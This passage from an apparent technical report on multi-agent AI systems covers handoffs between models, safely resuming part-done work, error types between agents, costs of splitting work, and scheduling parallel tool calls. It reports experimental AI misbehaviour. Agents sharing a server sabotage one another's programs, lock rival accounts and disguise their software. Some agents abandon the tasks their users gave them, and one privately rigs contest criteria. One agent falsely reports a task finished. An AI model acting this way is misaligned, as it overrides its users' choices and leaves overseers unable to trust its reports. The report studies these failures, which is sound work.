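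When the weak model took over from the strong one, the history helped. Removing it reduced success by 4.7 percentage points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT, and the weak model needed more steps to reconstruct what the strong one had worked out.

This also helps explain why KC and Budathoki found that history helped every receiver. Their main experiment always started with Qwen, which was the best of their three models at taking over from files alone. A history may help most when the sender is at least as capable as the receiver. KC and Budathoki also warned the successor to verify the history, whereas Ganz and colleagues normally passed it on without saying that the model had changed. When they did tell Opus that another model had done the earlier work, success rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, and the cost rose slightly.

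Escalating to the strong model later tended to recover less of its advantage. With the full history, Opus closed 57% of the gap after an early switch and 39% after a late one. Switching from the strong model to a weaker one late kept more of the strong model's quality but saved less money.

These patterns may not carry over to other kinds of work. In conversations that revealed the user's requirements one message at a time, escalation with Claude recovered 86% of the strong model's advantage and downshift recovered only 31%, because only the second model saw the complete request. In a web research test with the GPT pair, escalation recovered almost all of the advantage but cost more than starting again.

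Ganz and colleagues chose the switch points in advance, so they didn't test the more natural policy of switching when the weak model gets stuck. A developer who follows that policy would switch mainly on difficult tasks. On the hardest group of tasks, the three Claude escalations with reduced history did cost less than using Opus throughout and recovered 65% to 74% of its advantage. But this group had only about 24 tasks at each switch point, and each task ran once per arrangement.

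### Finishing only what remains

Restarting carries little risk in a coding test because the developer can discard the files. It is riskier once the refund agent has paid the $60 but not yet sent the email, since a new agent could pay again, or see the payment and wrongly treat the job as finished.

*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2026) uses a similar example. A user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent selects invoice INV-42, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. The next agent must not choose another invoice or pay this one again, but it still has to send the receipt. The user's choice of invoice would have been binding even before the payment.

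The method first lists what is fixed and what remains, before the second model proposes anything. For the invoice, the confirmed choice and the completed payment are fixed, and delivering the receipt remains. The second model can't change this list, so it can't drop the receipt simply by not mentioning it.

The second model then proposes a complete plan for the remaining work, using a copy of the environment if one is available. Before allowing any change to the real environment, the system checks the whole plan against the list and rejects it if it repeats the payment or omits the receipt. If the plan passes, the system carries it out and uses receipts from the real environment to decide whether each item is finished, because sending an email successfully in the copy doesn't show that anyone received one.

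Checking actions one at a time wouldn't do the same job, because it could block a second payment but would miss a receipt that the agent never tries to send.

Deng and colleagues added these parts one by one in five collections of tool-using tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5:

- An ordinary takeover scored 58.9% on average and cost $68.82 in total.
- With the list of fixed and remaining work, but only step-by-step checks, the score was 62.1% and the cost $47.06.
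- Adding a complete plan gave 65.4% for $45.25.
- The full method, with checks on the whole plan and on the real receipts, gave 70.8% for $38.80.

GPT-5.5 scored 69.6% when it did every task from the beginning, so the full method did about as well for roughly a third of the cost. The saving was larger with the GPT-5.6 pair, Luna and Sol. But when a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, started the tasks and handed over to Sol, the system scored five percentage points lower than Sol alone.

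This works only if the list is complete. In an audit, the system found 62 of 68 lasting changes that the tasks still required. The six it missed were implicit updates, where the request didn't name the item that needed changing. Later checks caught four of the resulting mistakes, but in two cases the agent reported that it had finished when it hadn't. The audit found no unsupported changes among 50 approved plans, although a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of several percent.

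The method also has no general way to undo a change. If a step fails after the real environment has changed, the system stops, and a later attempt has to make a new list from whatever state the environment is in.

### Which errors people find at handoffs

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a broader set of handoff failures to develop AgentAsk, a small model that generates questions when it detects a possible error in a message between agents. Annotators examined 824 execution logs and sorted the errors in these messages into four types.

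Signal corruption, where a wrong value or distorted result passes to the next agent as if it were correct, was the most common problem, at 36.8%. For example, the triage agent might write $600 instead of $60. Data gaps, where the message leaves out something the receiver needs, made up 29.1%. Referential drift, where the agents use the same words for different things, made up 27.3%. An example is "the order" when the customer has placed two. The remaining 6.8% were capability gaps, where the work goes to an agent that can't do it. The annotators applied these labels consistently, with an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

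The four shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of errors, not the proportion of handoffs that fail. The mix changed when Lin and colleagues later ran AgentAsk on standard tests. Data gaps were the most common type, at 36.8%, and signal corruption fell to 30.9%.

A weakened requirement doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types. The message "ID check still outstanding" is true, refers to the right check and goes to an agent that can wait for it, but it omits the prohibition on acting before the check is done. An annotator might call that omission a data gap, but one who looked only for missing facts could easily mark the message correct. A low count of data gaps is therefore weak evidence that agents are passing requirements on intact.

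### Four remedies and the same refund

The remedies for these losses are to give handoffs a fixed format, state blocking conditions explicitly, let agents ask questions, and give the receiver access to the original record. Each would catch a different mistake in the identity case.

A fixed schema is a list of fields that every handoff must contain. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends schemas as one of the most useful controls on miscommunication between agents. In its example, an assistant sends a booking agent a free-form request for a flight to Sydney without giving the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had followed a schema, the booking agent would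 have found two empty fields and asked for the missing details.

The shop could likewise require a field for the customer's identity status and block the handoff if the field is empty. But a simple form would accept the word "outstanding", which would leave the refund agent no better informed. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) goes further with a schema that has a separate entry for every mandatory requirement and an exact quotation from the request. In the refund case, quoting the shop's policy would keep the word "until", which a summary might lose.

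The experiments suggest that the choice of fields matters more than structure itself. In the coding takeovers, structured notes did no better overall than free-form summaries. In Sun and colleagues' tests, compression that preserved the schema still weakened 27.8% of the handoffs. However, it led to no forbidden actions, while the rate of forbidden actions was 31.9% with compression through several summaries.

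Their repairs show which field did most of the work. They divided a blocking condition into four parts, and for the refund these could read:

- **Stop:** do not issue the refund.
- **Prerequisite:** the shop has confirmed the customer's identity.
- **Authority:** the accounts team, which can confirm it.
- **Fallback:** send the customer a verification link.

Without any repair, executors chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Restoring only the prerequisite lowered the rate to 73.4%, while restoring only the stop label lowered it to zero. The executor had instructions to obey explicit blocking conditions, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, it seems sound to hand over an instruction, such as "Do not refund until the accounts team confirms identity", rather than only a description, such as "Identity not confirmed".

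The other parts still matter after the refund agent has stopped. It might accept the customer's own assurance if the authority is missing, or refuse the refund and leave the customer with no way to proceed if the fallback is missing.

Clarifying questions can fill a gap that the schema's designer didn't foresee. AgentAsk raised average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points across four multi-agent frameworks. The abstract's higher figure, up to 4.69 points, came from using GPT-5 to ask the questions, which was more expensive. AgentAsk judged a single question enough for 82.5% of data gaps but only 58.3% of cases of referential drift. All of these tests involved mathematics, general knowledge or writing code, and none had an agent ask whether a rule allowed a payment.

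The refund agent also has to check the right source. If it asks the customer, a fraudster can say yes. The triage agent, which it can't ask directly under ordinary delegation, may repeat the same mistake with more confidence. The refund agent should check the shop's own records to see whether the accounts team has confirmed this customer's identity.

Access to the original record can compensate for a damaged handoff. Sun and colleagues left the damaged handoffs unchanged and varied the executor's information or instructions. Executors had originally chosen a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. A mild instruction to check for visible authorisation reduced this to 1.6%, and providing the result of a permission lookup reduced it to zero. A lookup at the moment of payment is also more current than a note. If the customer confirms her identity five minutes after the triage agent writes its handoff,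 only the record will include the confirmation.

An agent can have access to the record without being sent the whole conversation. The coding studies found that a full history can be very long, and that a strong model sometimes does better without a weaker model's account. The refund agent could start with a short note and tools to look up the identity status and the relevant policy. It would then need to read the earlier conversation only if the records left a question unresolved.

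The shop should also correct the note. The authorisation checks left 95.3% of the handoffs as weak as before, even though nearly all the executors now behaved correctly. If the refund agent looks up the identity status and refuses to pay, but the old note stays in the shared record, a separate agent that writes to customers could read "Parcel lost, refund $60" and tell the customer that her money is on its way.

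## When dividing work among agents helps and when it hurts

Since any transfer can lose information, a second agent should do something that one agent couldn't. In the shop, it isn't obvious that the second agent does. The triage and refund agents have five tools between them, which a single agent could easily handle. That agent would also have kept the rule about confirming a customer's identity in its context instead of passing it on in a note.

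### What more agents can add

The clearest benefit is parallel search. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a research system with Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents had outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by splitting the task among its sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

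Those models are now old, and the result may be due less to dividing the work than to using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Its single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. The 90.2% comparison doesn't appear to have held tokens equal, so a single agent with a larger token budget might have closed some of the gap, though not all of it if the material was too long for one context window.

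Separate contexts can also keep irrelevant material away from the main agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a support agent that needs to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history, most of it useless for the diagnosis. A sub-agent could read the history and return 50 to 100 tokens, but a better tool might do the same without a second model. Anthropic's *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) advises developers to have tools return only the fields the model needs.

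The remaining benefit is specialisation. An agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to choose the right one, and some jobs need conflicting instructions, such as strict rule-following for compliance and free invention for brainstorming. Anthropic's tool search is a simpler option to try first. It lets a model load tool descriptions as needed, which can cut token use by up to 85%.

Checking finished work is a good job for a separate agent because a tester needs the program and the criteria, but not the reasons behind each line of code. Anthropic warns that testing agents tend to run one or two tests and declare success, so their instructions should require every test.

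### What they cost

In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go to copying some of the context to each agent, exchanging messages between agents, and summarising results. Multi-agent systems also often take longer overall, even though the agents work in parallel, because they do so much more computation.

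Whether dividing work among agents helps depends largely on where the developer divides it. In one Anthropic experiment, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the software. All four needed context on the same feature, so every handoff required an explanation. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information it requires instead of by type of activity. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, whereas two agents can research Asian and European markets separately because they don't need to communicate.

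Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to merge many of their sub-agents into one agent. This agent keeps the whole conversation and loads skills, which are sets of instructions for particular jobs, when it needs them. Many companies had given each team its own sub-agent, so the system came to resemble the organisation chart. One company had a dozen specialist agents behind a single customer-facing agent, and found that they made it hard to keep a consistent style and added delays that customers noticed.

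The evidence for this advice is thin. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news report on the advice, mentions one unnamed customer that measured roughly twice the speed of its multi-agent design. Shazal and Koen make the broader claim that a single agent with skills "consistently" beat both sub-agents and one enormous prompt in several companies' systems. The October article cites the same comparisons but says "frequently". Neither source gives scores, sample sizes or customer names. Companies that merged their agents and regretted it may also be less likely to appear in such accounts.

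Still, the reasoning fits shopping well. A customer who wants to return a kettle may need her order history, her basket and the catalogue within a few messages, and an agent that covers only returns would have to ask for the rest. Shazal and Koen make an exception for self-contained jobs such as deep research, where a sub-agent can read widely and return a short answer. They also suggest a full handoff when a regulated service, such as a pharmacy, already has its own agent.

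The shop could reasonably follow this advice and merge its two agents. The best reason to keep them separate would be to give them different permissions, which *Building agents* lists among the things sub-agents do well. An agent that reads every incoming message is more exposed to hostile text, so the shop may not want to give it the payment tool.

### A break-even point

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, propose a way to calculate how long a task must be before handing off to a fresh agent is worthwhile. Their method is for tasks that consist of a chain of steps, and their example is a ledger with one transaction per step.

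A single agent carries the whole history, and its error rate may rise as its context grows. The attention tax is the extra risk at a given step compared with an agent that starts afresh. But a fresh agent has to rely on a note from its predecessor, and the handoff tax is the extra risk from whatever the note leaves out. (Ganz and colleagues used "handoff tax" for something else, the cost of changing models partway through a task.)

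Anchan and Sen measure risk as a loss, g = −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the probability that a step fails. For small risks the two numbers are almost the same, so a 2% chance of failure is a loss of about 0.02. Losses can be added from step to step, and a task with a total loss of G succeeds with probability e^(−G). The handoff tax, h, is then:

h = G(note) − G(history) + Σ [g(context with history) − g(context with note)]

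G(note) is the total loss over the next few steps for an agent that starts from the note, and G(history) is the loss for one that continues with the full history. Their difference alone would understate the loss caused by the missing information, because the agent with the full history also has a longer context to process. The sum corrects for this by adding back the advantage of the shorter context at each step.

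The model assumes that:

- steps fail independently, and one failure ruins the task;
- a longer context never makes a step more reliable, and more thinking never makes it less reliable;
- each step adds the same amount of text to the context;
- the handoff tax is never negative, is the same at every handoff, and doesn't rise when the note gets longer.

Both designs also get the same thinking budget per step. The first assumption is probably the weakest, because real agents sometimes catch their mistakes and some ledgers are harder than others.

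In Anchan and Sen's illustrative example, the instructions are 1,000 tokens long, each transaction adds 400 tokens, and a handoff note is 300 tokens. Each step has a loss of 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context, and the handoff tax is 0.02. Each past transaction therefore adds 400 × 0.000005 = 0.002 to the loss of every later step.

Suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction. Each handoff adds a loss of 0.0215, made up of 0.02 for the handoff itself and 0.0015 for reading the note. In a ledger with L transactions, a single agent instead loses an average of 0.001 × L at each step after the first, because its context holds half the ledger's history on average. The two losses are equal at L = 21.5, so dividing the work does better for ledgers of 22 or more transactions. In general, dividing the work does better when L > 2(h + λs)/(λk), where h is the loss per handoff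 excluding the note, λ is the loss per token, s is the length of the note in tokens and k is the number of tokens added per step.

Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. The best number of steps per agent in a long task is roughly √(2h/λk), which is about 4.5 here. The table shows the chance of completing the whole ledger without an error, calculated from the same numbers.

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
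|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

When each agent handles five transactions, dividing the work is already slightly better at 10 transactions, so the figure of 22 applies only to the most fragmented design. But if the error rate doesn't rise as the context grows, one agent does at least as well for any number of transactions.

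Anchan and Sen then tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on real ledgers. They measured its error rate at different context lengths and the handoff tax in separate runs, and predicted that agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. The divided system did better at all three lengths they tested, reaching the correct final balance in 64% of ledgers with 20 transactions, compared with 49% for the single agent. At 50 transactions the figures were 18% and 4%, and at 100 they were 10% and zero.

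The experiments confirmed the winner but not the break-even point, because no run was shorter than 20 transactions. The details of the analysis were settled after all the runs were complete. The measured handoff tax was also very uncertain, with an estimate of 0.026 for errors in individual transactions and a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.16.

The token counts are an exception to Anthropic's estimate that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents. At 100 transactions, the single agent processed 2 million input tokens per ledger because it reread its growing history at every step, while the divided system processed 200,000. Caching would narrow the difference in cost, since Shazal and Koen put the price of rereading cached text at a tenth of the normal rate.

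Adding agents may still be the wrong remedy when a long context causes errors. In another test of the same model, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of responses missing the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Repeating the answer-line instruction beside the question might fix this, though they didn't try it. In the model, compaction would give a single agent the same benefit as a chain of fresh agents, so the choice is about how much history to carry.

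### When safety is nobody's job

The ledger model counts errors in individual steps. A team can also fail when every agent completes its own part and none checks the whole. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looks for it in teams of Claude models.

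In the first task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Either one agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't message one another.

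The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

The second task was a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A good result from one agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will behave. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write ten consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, and most of the other models showed smaller differences.

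To look for the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed harm, and tried to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to four in the sepsis task, but only from 12 to 10 in the recommender task. Diffusion of responsibility seems to explain most of the sepsis gap and little of the recommender gap. Even the sepsis result is a correlation, because the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't assign them.

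Some of the proposed remedies worked much better than others. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat for the team | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

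The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file, including other coders' work. This made the team more likely to test the program and repair it. The document seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the whole system's safety. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either.

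A program that treated every patient regardless of the budget would catch every case, so a higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean a better decision here. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore used the single agent's compromise as their target. The job was also small enough for one coder, and splitting it into eight connected modules is the sort of division Anthropic advises against. Even so, many companies divide work this way, and giving one agent authority over the result takes little effort. The shop could make the refund agent responsible for the whole refund, including confirming that the identity check has happened, and let it hold the payment.

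### Groups of agents with no one in control

The agent teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied had a manager and a common goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes looser groups, in which agents mostly worked as equals on separate machines. How well these agents did depended on how much they needed one another to complete their tasks.

Agents did well at searching for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents with assigned areas found 21 using 6.5 million. However, about half of the flaws the group found were outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The methods had only 12 flaws in common, so running both was worthwhile.

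Building a game together was harder because one agent's changes could break another's. With 80 agents, groups of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes, respectively, and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely because they kept to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their work. Making one agent the chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Having a chief executive evidently doesn't guarantee coordination, but this experiment didn't measure safety and can't be compared directly with the safety lead's results.

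Groups also struggled to combine information held by different members. Anthropic gave four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was given to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

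Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started a game project at once, 18 gave their code branch the same name. This limits the value of asking several copies and taking a vote. In one version of Anchan and Sen's model, if each agent is wrong 10% of the time and all the copies share one outcome half the time, adding more votes cannot reduce the error rate below 5%. Similar behaviour can overload a shared service. In another Anthropic experiment, agents competing for a job queue made 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117.

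The most serious failures came from conflicting instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the server's software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and nobody had decided which task took priority. Over four hours, the agents generally came to assume that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, locked rival accounts and disguised their own software to protect it.

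Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting out the others or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though some truces came only after one agent had locked out the rest. In the better cases, the agents recognised that they had incompatible orders, removed their hostile programs and asked a person to decide.

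In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the programming languages, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them. The agent working in Rust privately looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The contest ended the fighting, but the agents had made a choice that belonged to their users. A lock that let only one agent change the server at a time would have prevented much of the damage, but a person would still have had to choose the language.

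## How queued and parallel tool calls are ordered, changed and cancelled

When an agent requests several actions at once, they can interfere with each other, just as the actions of different agents sharing a server can. In turn 4 of the refund trace, the refund has to run before the email, or the customer may get a written promise of money that isn't coming. The policy check and the shipping record lookup in turn 3 can run in either order or at the same time, because both only read data.

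Developers can't always tell from a model provider's documentation which order to expect. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *Concurrency without Model Changes* that some providers encourage developers to run a turn's calls at the same time, but don't specify what should happen if one call fails or two conflict. Other providers' sample code runs the calls in the order the model wrote them, but the providers don't guarantee this order.

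### Sequential, parallel and asynchronous calls

In sequential calling, the model requests at most one call per turn and waits for the result. In parallel calling, it can request several calls in one turn, and the runtime may execute them at the same time, but the next turn starts only after all of them finish. In asynchronous calling, the model keeps working while calls are running.

The usual message format requires a result for every tool call before the conversation can continue, so asynchronous calls need a workaround. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes one in which the runtime starts the call in the background and waits briefly. If the call finishes in time, the runtime returns the result as usual. Otherwise, it returns an interim result indicating that the work is still running and adds the real result to the conversation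 later. The alternative is to build one tool that submits a job and another that checks on it, but this requires the model to make extra calls and decide how often to check.

A runtime can also move a long-running call into the background. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding-agent engine that does this with shell commands. When a long build passes its time limit, the engine detaches it and lets it continue, since killing it would discard its partial output. The engine then notifies the agent when the build ends.

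### Which calls can run together

A dependency graph records which calls have to wait for which others. A call may have to wait because it needs another call's output, or because both use the same data and at least one changes it. The model may also need to read one result before deciding whether to make the next call.

Suppose the refund agent also has the order lookup tool. The shop now bases refunds only on the order and the policy, and needs the shipping record only for its claim against the carrier. The refund must then wait for the order lookup and the policy check, but the shipping lookup can run independently.

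| Call | Takes | Waits for | Starts | Ends | If the order lookup fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 3 s | Nothing | 0 s | 3 s | Fails at 3 s |
| Policy check | 2 s | Nothing | 0 s | 2 s | Has already finished, and its result stands |
| Refund | 1 s | Order lookup and policy check | 3 s | 4 s | The runtime cancels it before it starts |
| Shipping record | 4 s | Nothing | 0 s | 4 s | Continues to the end |

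The four calls take 10 seconds when run one after another. A runtime that follows the graph takes 4 seconds, because it starts three calls at once and the refund as soon as the order lookup ends. No schedule could be faster, since the shipping record alone takes 4 seconds, as does the order lookup followed by the refund. Ordinary parallel calling would take 5 seconds, because the refund would go into a second turn that couldn't start until the shipping record arrived, even though the refund doesn't need it.

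If the order lookup fails, the runtime cancels only the refund. It would also cancel any call that depended on the refund, such as an email quoting the payment reference. If the call for the shipping record had failed instead, the runtime would cancel nothing. The refund is easy to cancel because it hasn't started, but cancelling a running call may not prevent its side effect.

These times leave out the model's own work. Feng and colleagues give the greatest possible speed-up over sequential calling as:

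R = (T_model + T_tools) / max(T_model, T_path)

T_model is the total time the model spends writing, T_tools is the sum of all the call times, and T_path is the time taken by the longest chain of dependent calls. Here T_tools is 10 seconds and T_path is 4. If the model writes for 2 seconds, the sequential run takes 12 seconds and the ideal one takes 4, a speed-up of 3. If it writes for 8 seconds, the runs take 18 and 8 seconds, and the speed-up falls to 2.25.

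The formula assumes that the model never needs to read a result before writing its next request. This is dangerous for a refund, because a model that requests all four calls at the start requests the refund before it has seen the order or the policy. The graph ensures that the policy check finishes first, but not that the policy allows the refund. The shop would need to give the model a turn to read the result before requesting the refund, or have the refund tool's own code block the payment when the policy doesn't allow it.

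LLMCompiler (2024) has a model write out the dependency graph first, and its runtime starts each call once the calls it depends on have finished. AsyncLM (2024) lets the model keep writing while calls run. Feng and colleagues object that planning the whole graph departs from the normal turn-by-turn format and often requires a modified model. They argue that with systems like AsyncLM, the model itself has to judge whether a new call is safe while others are pending.

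### Placeholders for missing results

In AsyncFC, built by Feng and colleagues, the runtime makes that decision. When the model requests the order lookup, the runtime starts it and immediately returns a future, a label for a result that doesn't exist yet. The future satisfies the message format, so the model can continue. The model can also use the label in another call, such as a refund of whatever amount the lookup returns. The runtime fills in $60 when the database returns the result.

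The runtime adds finished results to the conversation between turns. If the model can't continue without a value, it calls a special function that waits for that value. AsyncFC doesn't require retraining the model or rewriting the tools, because it changes only the tool descriptions that the model receives.

By default, the scheduler treats every call as if it might read or change anything, so it runs calls one at a time in the order the model wrote them. The only time saved comes from the model writing while a call runs. To let calls overlap, a developer has to declare what each tool reads and writes, using paths like file paths. The order lookup might read `orders/1182`, while the refund reads the same path and writes `payments/1182`. The scheduler delays a call that conflicts with an earlier one or needs the result of an unfinished call as an argument. Paths can include the order number,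 so refunds for different orders can run at the same time.

When a call fails, AsyncFC cancels every later call that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and leaves the rest alone. It then sends the model a message for each affected call, stating whether the call failed or the runtime cancelled it because of another failure. In the worked example, the messages would show that the order lookup had failed and that the refund had never started. If the model received only "refund failed", it might retry the refund or tell the customer that the bank had refused the payment. If the messages arrive after the model's final turn, AsyncFC gives the model more turns to recover.

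Feng and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of their tests. The most convincing result is from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repairs, run with GPT-5.6 Sol and the tools' real running times. AsyncFC finished 1.40 times as fast as the original agent, while ordinary parallel calling was only 1.04 times as fast. AsyncFC solved 79.3% of the tasks, compared with 79.0% for the original agent. It achieved its speedup even with a cautious rule that let nothing run alongside Python programs or tests.

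The speed-up on web searches was 1.26 times, but the test was less natural. The researchers joined pairs of unrelated searches to create work that could overlap, and used GPT-4o. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 53.2% when they added AsyncFC to sequential calling, and stayed at 50.0% when they added it to parallel calling. With only about 30 pairs in each comparison, the test could easily miss a real loss of several points.

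The scheduler can also go wrong if a developer's declarations are incomplete. To see whether a model could write them, Feng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label a set of tools and compared its labels with human ones for 1,812 pairs of functions. It missed a dependency in 3.8% of the pairs and added an unnecessary one in another 3.8%. Most pairs had no dependency to miss, so the model missed about one in five of the dependencies that existed. A missing dependency could let a refund start before the policy check has finished, while an unnecessary one only slows execution. Task accuracy was still 68.0%, the same as with ordinary parallel calling, so few of the missed dependencies can have mattered in that test.

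Feng and colleagues suggest using AsyncFC for actions whose results the model doesn't need immediately, such as booking tickets or sending emails. This makes sense for speed, but these actions have side effects. A model that moves on while a refund is pending may write its next message as though the refund had succeeded.

### Letting reads overlap and keeping writes in order

Sema Code uses a simpler rule that needs no dependency graph. Its engine runs a batch of calls in parallel if all of them only read, and runs the whole batch in order if any of them writes. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise describes parallel reads as relatively safe and warns that parallel writes can leave data inconsistent.

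The rule is easy to check, but it loses much of the speed that parallel calls could provide. If the model requested all four calls from the worked example in one batch, the refund would force the other three to run one at a time, and the batch would take the full 10 seconds. Sema Code also counts any shell command as a write, so even a harmless search run through the shell slows the rest of its batch.

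Other toolkits have different defaults. Anthropic's toolkit runs its built-in read-only tools in parallel and runs those that change something one after another. It treats a developer's own tool as one that changes something unless the developer marks it read-only. OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, runs one call at a time by default, and raising that limit is experimental. Strands Agents runs all of a turn's calls at once. The table shows what each default would mean for the original refund trace.

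| Toolkit | Turn 3: policy check and shipping record | Turn 4: refund and email |
|---|---|---|
| Sema Code | Together | In order |
| Anthropic | In order, unless the developer marks both tools read-only | In order |
| OpenHands | In order | In order |
| Strands Agents | Together | Together |
| AsyncFC, no declarations | In order, while the model continues | In order, while the model continues |
| AsyncFC, with declarations | Together | Depends on what the developer declares |

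The last cell shows a weakness in tracking dependencies by data alone. The refund changes the payment records and the email changes the outbox, so accurate declarations could show no conflict, and AsyncFC would run the two calls at the same time. But the email depends on the refund, because it tells the customer that the money is coming. The shop could let AsyncFC detect this dependency by requiring a payment reference in the email. The model would then have to pass the refund's future as an argument, and AsyncFC would hold the email until the refund succeeded and cancel it if the refund failed.

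Even if a runtime ran the two calls in order, the email would still go out after a failed refund unless the runtime stopped at the error. A developer therefore needs to check both the order a runtime uses and whether it abandons the rest of a batch after an error.

If a user interrupts Sema Code after the model has requested several calls but before they start, the engine records a cancellation result for each one. Without those results, the next request to the model would contain unanswered calls and could cause an error.

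Two agents can conflict even when each agent's own calls run in order. Suppose two refund agents look up order 1182, see that nobody has refunded it, and each decide to issue a refund. If a lock allows only one refund call at a time, the second agent waits and then refunds the customer again. *Atomix* (2026) describes this weakness as the gap between reading, planning and writing. A lock on the whole workflow would close the gap, but would also hold up unrelated work.

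*CoAgent* (2026) proposes using the model's judgment instead. An agent whose data has changed reviews what it read and did, and repeats only the actions that relied on the outdated value. It can ignore the change if another agent has only added a line to a log file. This could save a lot of work in a code repository, but repeating an action can't undo a payment that has already gone out. The refund tool would have to recheck the order's status at the moment of payment.

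### A manager that rewrites the plan

The schedulers described so far follow fixed rules, which can't detect when a subtask has become pointless. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) uses a model, called the manager, to make that decision. The manager divides a job into a dependency graph of subtasks, and up to four sub-agents work on them at once, each operating its own virtual computer. Whenever a sub-agent finishes, the manager receives its report and recent screenshots and may edit the graph by adding or removing a subtask, changing a subtask's instructions or dependencies, or cancelling one that is running.

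In one example, the job is to change a document's font to Times New Roman. The first sub-agent reports that the font isn't installed, so the manager adds a subtask to install it, reopen the document and try applying the font again. A scheduler like AsyncFC's could have reported the failure and cancelled anything that depended on the failed step, but couldn't have come up with the new subtask.

In the main experiments, Koh and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the manager and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, for the sub-agents. They compared this setup with a single Qwen agent. Their cost figures cover only the manager, because they ran the sub-agents on their own hardware.

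| Test | Success, one agent | Success, with manager | Median time, one agent | Median time, with manager | Manager cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, desktop tasks | 43.8% | 48.5% | 26.6 min | 21.4 min | $0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web, web tasks | 52.2% | 55.6% | 18.5 min | 33.6 min | $0.38 |
| WebTailBench, varied web tasks | 20.8% | 29.5% | 39.0 min | 55.2 min | $0.46 |
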